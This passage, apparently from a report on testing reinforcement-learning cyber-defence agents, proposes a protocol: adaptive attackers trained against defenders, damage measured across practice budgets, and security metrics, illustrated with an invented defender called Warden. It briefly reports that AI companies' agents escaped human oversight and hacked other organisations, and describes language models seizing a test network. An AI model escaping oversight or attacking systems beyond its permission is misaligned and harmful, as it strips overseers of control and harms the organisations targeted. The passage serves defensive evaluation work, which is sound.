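With only 20 copies, the 95 per cent interval for the detection rate runs from about 68 to 99 per cent. If the rate were 68 per cent, a failed attack would raise the probability that the real defender is sound from 50 to 76 per cent, compared with 91 per cent if the rate were 90 per cent. Planted weaknesses may also be easier to find than those a neural network acquires in training, so even 76 per cent could be too high.

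An optimised attacker should also do at least as much damage as any script with the same abilities. In *Trident*, the PPO-trained attacker did less damage against HMARL4 than a script with the same abilities.

### Damage at different budgets

A single score against a trained attacker depends on how long the attacker trained. *Trident*'s results for two defenders show why testers should measure damage at several budgets:

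| Defender | Standard script | Untrained planner | Planner after 2,400 practice episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP, retrained | −202 | −499 | −2,084 |
| H-MARL Expert | −133 | −598 | −850 |

KEEP did better than H-MARL Expert against the untrained planner but far worse against the trained one. A security team would therefore prefer H-MARL Expert if it expected an attacker to practise on a copy of the defender, and might prefer KEEP if it didn't. The untrained planner's scores are only approximate, though, because they leave out failed programs.

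Results at only two practice budgets cannot show when KEEP's losses began to grow. A better test would measure damage after, say, 0, 150, 600 and 2,400 practice episodes, with several training runs at each. If damage is still rising at the largest budget, the last measurement is not the worst case. A flat curve is more reassuring, but the tester should confirm it with a second training method. For attacks on the defender's observations, the budget could instead be the number of compromised hosts whose readings the attacker can falsify.

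### Unseen networks and simple rivals

An easy test can hide differences between agents. McFadden and colleagues trained two agents to find SQL injection flaws, which let an attacker send commands to a website's database. One agent trained on sites with and without filters for dangerous input, and the other only on sites without filters. On unfiltered test sites, the agents found 88.5 and 88.7 per cent of the flaws. On filtered sites, the agent with mixed training found 41.1 per cent and the other 29.8 per cent. These agents attack websites rather than defend networks, but a defender tested only on simple layouts could also look better than it is.

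Training on varied networks may help, though the evidence is thin. Rice and colleagues found that KEEP's released training program uses a single network layout. In one comparison, which they ran with only one training seed, a copy trained on one layout finished 70 points behind one trained on new layouts throughout, although the single-layout copy had led at all four earlier checkpoints.

Test networks and attackers lose their value once developers can train on them. An independent organiser could keep them secret, run submitted defenders against them, and replace them regularly.

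Comparing an agent with simpler defenders helps to show whether a good score comes from its learned policy. Rice and colleagues' audit of CAGE 4 defenders included the three-level version of HC-MARL, which scored −146.2 with a filter that used signs of compromise to restrict its actions. Without the filter it scored −388.5, so its lead over earlier defenders came from the filter. Testing a fixed rule with the same filter would show how much the learning adds. CAGE 2 was already open to simpler defenders, since Kiely and colleagues list entries that did not use deep reinforcement learning.

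### Outcomes that a security team can use

Hicks and colleagues recommend recording which hosts are attacked, how often and in what way, and where the defender acts. For a network like the one in CAGE 4, four measures would cover most of what a security team needs to know.

*Compromised host-steps* are the share of all pairs of protected host and time step in which the attacker has access to the host. With KEEP as the defender, the standard attacker held 18.9 per cent. An evaluation needs other measures as well, because this one doesn't capture how much damage the attacker does with each host. In runs where a rule supervised KEEP, the standard attacker held 20.8 per cent and the impact-focused attacker 20.1 per cent, even though the impact-focused attacker is designed to do much more damage with each host it holds.

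*Impact on critical servers* counts completed disruptions and measures how long users cannot reach each service. This distinguishes an attacker that only has access to a server from one that stops the organisation's work.

*Time to recovery* is the time from the attacker's first access to a host until the defender removes the attacker. Testers must include hosts that the defender never recovers. If a defender restores three hosts after ten steps each and never recovers a fourth, leaving out the fourth gives an average of ten steps. Testers can avoid this problem by reporting the share of compromises that end within 20 steps, which is 75 per cent in this example.

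*False-alarm disruption* is the harm caused by acting on healthy hosts. Against the standard attacker, about 42 of KEEP's 77 Restores per episode hit hosts with no attacker present. Each Restore takes five steps, so these 42 take up about 210 host-steps. KEEP also carries out about 103 Removes, of which 24.1 per cent hit a compromised host, compared with about 19 per cent if it picked protected hosts at random. Running the defender with no attacker would show how much it disrupts the network in normal operation.

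Averages can hide rare disasters, so McFadden and colleagues recommend also reporting a measure of the worst results, such as the mean of the worst 5 per cent of episodes. Military exercises already score human teams on outcomes. Garside's *Elastic on Defence Cyber Marvel 2026* describes a British exercise with more than 2,500 participants, in which umpires scored system availability, attack detection, incident reporting and system restoration.

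### One imagined defender, from threat model to claim

Suppose a company has built a CAGE 4 defender called Warden. All the figures for Warden and its rivals below are invented. In the threat model, a group wants to stop the network's operations and starts from one compromised machine. The group has bought Warden, so it can practise against a running copy for up to 2,400 episodes, but it cannot read the weights. It can use all the simulator's ordinary attack actions, but it cannot falsify alerts or alter messages between the defenders.

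The company trains Warden five times and chooses one copy for the test before seeing any test scores. It compares this copy with KEEP, H-MARL Expert and a short rule that restores any host after its second alert. The testers use three attack methods, train each five times against every defender, and keep the most damaging attacker for each defender. They score that attacker again on 500 new episodes. If Warden's returns vary as much as KEEP's did against the impact-focused attacker, its mean return will have a standard error of about 14 points.

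The results per episode are:

| Defender and attacker | Return | Host-steps compromised | Completed disruptions | Compromises ended within 20 steps | Healthy hosts restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warden, no attacker | −48 | 0% | 0 | – | 31 |
| Warden, standard script | −140 | 12% | 6 | 81% | 30 |
| Warden, unseen impact-focused script | −410 | 13% | 38 | 77% | 32 |
| Warden, attacker trained against it | −720 | 19% | 71 | 60% | 55 |
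| Alert rule, attacker trained against it | −1,050 | 24% | 104 | 48% | 62 |
| Warden, attacker that can read its weights | −1,900 | 37% | 190 | 29% | 70 |

The attack methods succeed on 18 of 20 weakened copies of Warden. The number of disruptions rises from 40 without practice to 58 after 600 practice episodes and 71 after 2,400, and it is 80 on secret network layouts.

The company also completes the disclosure checklist from Rice and colleagues:

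| Item | What to state | Warden's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Artefact | The weights file's size and digital fingerprint, the code version, and whether the copy is released or retrained | Released copy, third of five training runs, fingerprint published |
| Sampling and spread | How the policy picks actions, all the seeds, the number of episodes, and what "±" means | Samples its actions; 500 episodes; "±" is the standard error over episodes |
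| Criterion and scenario | What the test scored, by what rule and in which scenario | Disruptions from the simulator's true state, in the standard five-defender scenario |
| Attacker | Which attacker the defender faced, as a limit on every claim | Named beside each result |
| Counting | Whether counts refer to orders or completed actions, where they come from, how many Restores of each kind there were, and whether every order passed through the simulator | Completed actions from a step-by-step log; 58 Restores ordered and 58 completed against the standard script; all orders passed through |

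These results would support the following claim:

> In the standard CAGE 4 scenario, the most damaging attacker we trained, which had 2,400 practice episodes, completed an average of 71 disruptions per episode against this copy of Warden. An attacker trained in the same way completed 104 against a simple alert rule. Warden allowed 80 on network layouts it had not seen. With no attacker present, it reinstalled 31 healthy hosts per episode. Our attack methods found 18 of 20 planted weaknesses, and damage was still rising at the largest budget. An attacker that could read Warden's weights caused 190 disruptions. We did not test falsified alerts, altered messages or real networks.

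A buyer that expects the weights to leak should plan for something closer to 190 disruptions than 71. Even without a leak, an attacker might train a substitute for Warden, as the attacker in Han and colleagues' work did for a different defender.

### Official test programmes

The closest official programme is CASTLE (Cyber Agents for Security Testing and Learning Environments), which DARPA (2022), the US defence research agency, announced in October 2022. It aims to make security assessments faster, repeatable and measurable. According to MeriTalk's *DARPA Seeks to Harness AI for Automated Cyber Assessments*, the work includes automatically creating realistic networks, learning to defend them while keeping operations running, and listing possible attack paths. HSToday describes a plan to run agents inside monitored subnets on live networks, which would be more realistic than any simulator.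 DARPA also promises public datasets that can serve as benchmarks after the programme ends (*Cyber Agents for Security Testing and Learning Environments*).

Under CASTLE, researchers at Vanderbilt University built an emulated version of the CAGE 2 network. SoS-VO's project report *Research Team Status* describes a demonstration on this network that highlighted differences from the CybORG simulator. In another report with the same title, the team claims that its defender is "robust to adaptive cyber-attacks". To compare that claim with other results, readers would need to know which attackers the team used and how much training those attackers had.

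Britain's AI Security Institute has tested attackers on a more realistic network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted route for the attacker. Two OpenAI language models took control of its research domain in every completed run. The network's machines had automatic protection, but no security team or AI system responded to incidents, so the test does not show how the attackers would fare against an active defender. A useful next test would add a learned defender to such a network and compare it with the alert rule.

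Armies are also buying AI agents that respond to attacks. In October 2026, The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* reported that the US Army was about to award two contracts for such agents. The Army also planned automated "purple teaming", in which attackers and defenders work together to test its defences, but gave no date. The report does not say whether the agents use reinforcement learning, but buyers would need much the same evidence either way.

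### What the full protocol would cost

Most of the computing in the Warden example goes into training attackers:

| Part of the test | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Attackers for four defenders (4 × 3 methods × 5 runs × 2,400) | 144,000 |
| Attackers for 20 weakened copies (20 × 3 methods × 2,400) | 144,000 |
| Final scores (4 defenders × 12 attackers × 500) | 24,000 |
| Total | 312,000 |

If each of the 312,000 simulated episodes took one minute on one processor core, they would take 5,200 core-hours, or a little over three days on 64 cores. Language-model attackers and attackers with full knowledge would add to that time. On an emulated network like Crate, where an episode takes about two and a half hours including preparation, running the same number of episodes one at a time would take about 89 years.

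Emulation is therefore practical only for a final check. Running each of the ten most informative attacker-defender pairings 30 times would take about a month on one Crate-sized network. A suitable network is also expensive to build. According to the University of Virginia's *RAMPART*, one university's subcontract under CASTLE is worth $2.15 million over four years.

Even a carefully built network can give the attacker an accidental advantage. In Zero Energy, a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Running the attackers may cost less than building the network. The median run with the faster model cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, so 100 runs would cost about $16,800, assuming an active defender did not make them longer.

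The protocol also lacks the single score that makes a leaderboard easy to read. The first CAGE challenge averaged each defender's results over three attackers and three episode lengths. The winner averaged −2.77, calculated from the figures in *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning*, but scored −8.09 against B-line over 100 steps. Three of its nine results were perfect scores of zero against an attacker that did nothing.

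When an evaluation reports many results, a developer can advertise whichever one looks best. Organisers can reduce this risk by choosing one main measure for each threat model in advance, such as completed disruptions after 2,400 practice episodes. They could still rank defenders, but only within each threat model.

### Should researchers release strong attackers?

*Trident* comes with public code and more than 13,000 attack records. Publishing such material helps other researchers check results and build on them. Rice and colleagues, for example, wrote their impact-focused attacker in *Trident*'s format.

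Releasing an attacker trained in CAGE 4 is probably low-risk. "Exploit a service" is a single command in the simulator, so an attacker trained there cannot break into a real machine by itself. CyberWheel is closer to real attacks because it bases its actions on Atomic Red Team, a library of tests that reproduce known techniques. The danger is greater if an attacker can operate real software or targets a defender that organisations already use. In those cases, researchers could tell the developer about the weakness first, then publish the method and the damage curves, and give the trained attacker only to approved testers. Keeping everything secret would leave buyers dependent on the developer's own tests.

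Running a strong attacker can be dangerous even if nobody releases it. The Vanguard USA mentions incidents in which AI companies' agents escaped human oversight and hacked other organisations. A test on real software therefore needs a network that the attacker cannot leave and someone who can stop the test.

### Why cheap shared benchmarks still matter

Few groups would have the resources to run the full protocol, and even fewer could repeat another group's evaluation. A free simulator lets many people look for errors and try new attacks on the same defender. Emerson and colleagues published both MiniCAGE and their corrected version of CAGE 2. Rice and colleagues could find the faults in CAGE 4 because its code was public.

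Rice and colleagues suggest changes to CAGE 4 that would help everyone who uses it. The simulator should openly reject orders to busy agents, or at least show that the agents are busy, and its documentation should list the Restore penalty. The evaluation script should fix the policy's random seed as well as the environment's. It should also save each action, reward and true state, so that others can calculate security outcomes. Finally, they suggest repairing the broken function for splitting the reward by host.

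A small laboratory can begin without waiting for these repairs. Writing a threat model and completing the checklist require almost no computing. Rice and colleagues have released their measuring tools, which record what the simulator actually did at each step. A laboratory could use them to test its own defender, KEEP, H-MARL Expert, an alert rule and a random policy against the standard attacker, the impact-focused one and *Trident*'s eight other scripts. At 100 episodes per pairing, this comes to 5,000 episodes, or about five hours on 16 cores if an episode takes a minute.

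The next step would be to train one kind of attacker three times against the laboratory's own defender and once against each of five copies, each with a planted weakness. With 2,400 practice episodes per attacker, this would take about 20 hours on the same machine. Even if the attackers found all five planted weaknesses, the 95 per cent interval for the detection rate would extend down to 48 per cent, so a failed attack on the laboratory's own defender would be weak evidence of robustness. A successful attack would expose a weakness that the standard CAGE 4 score might miss.
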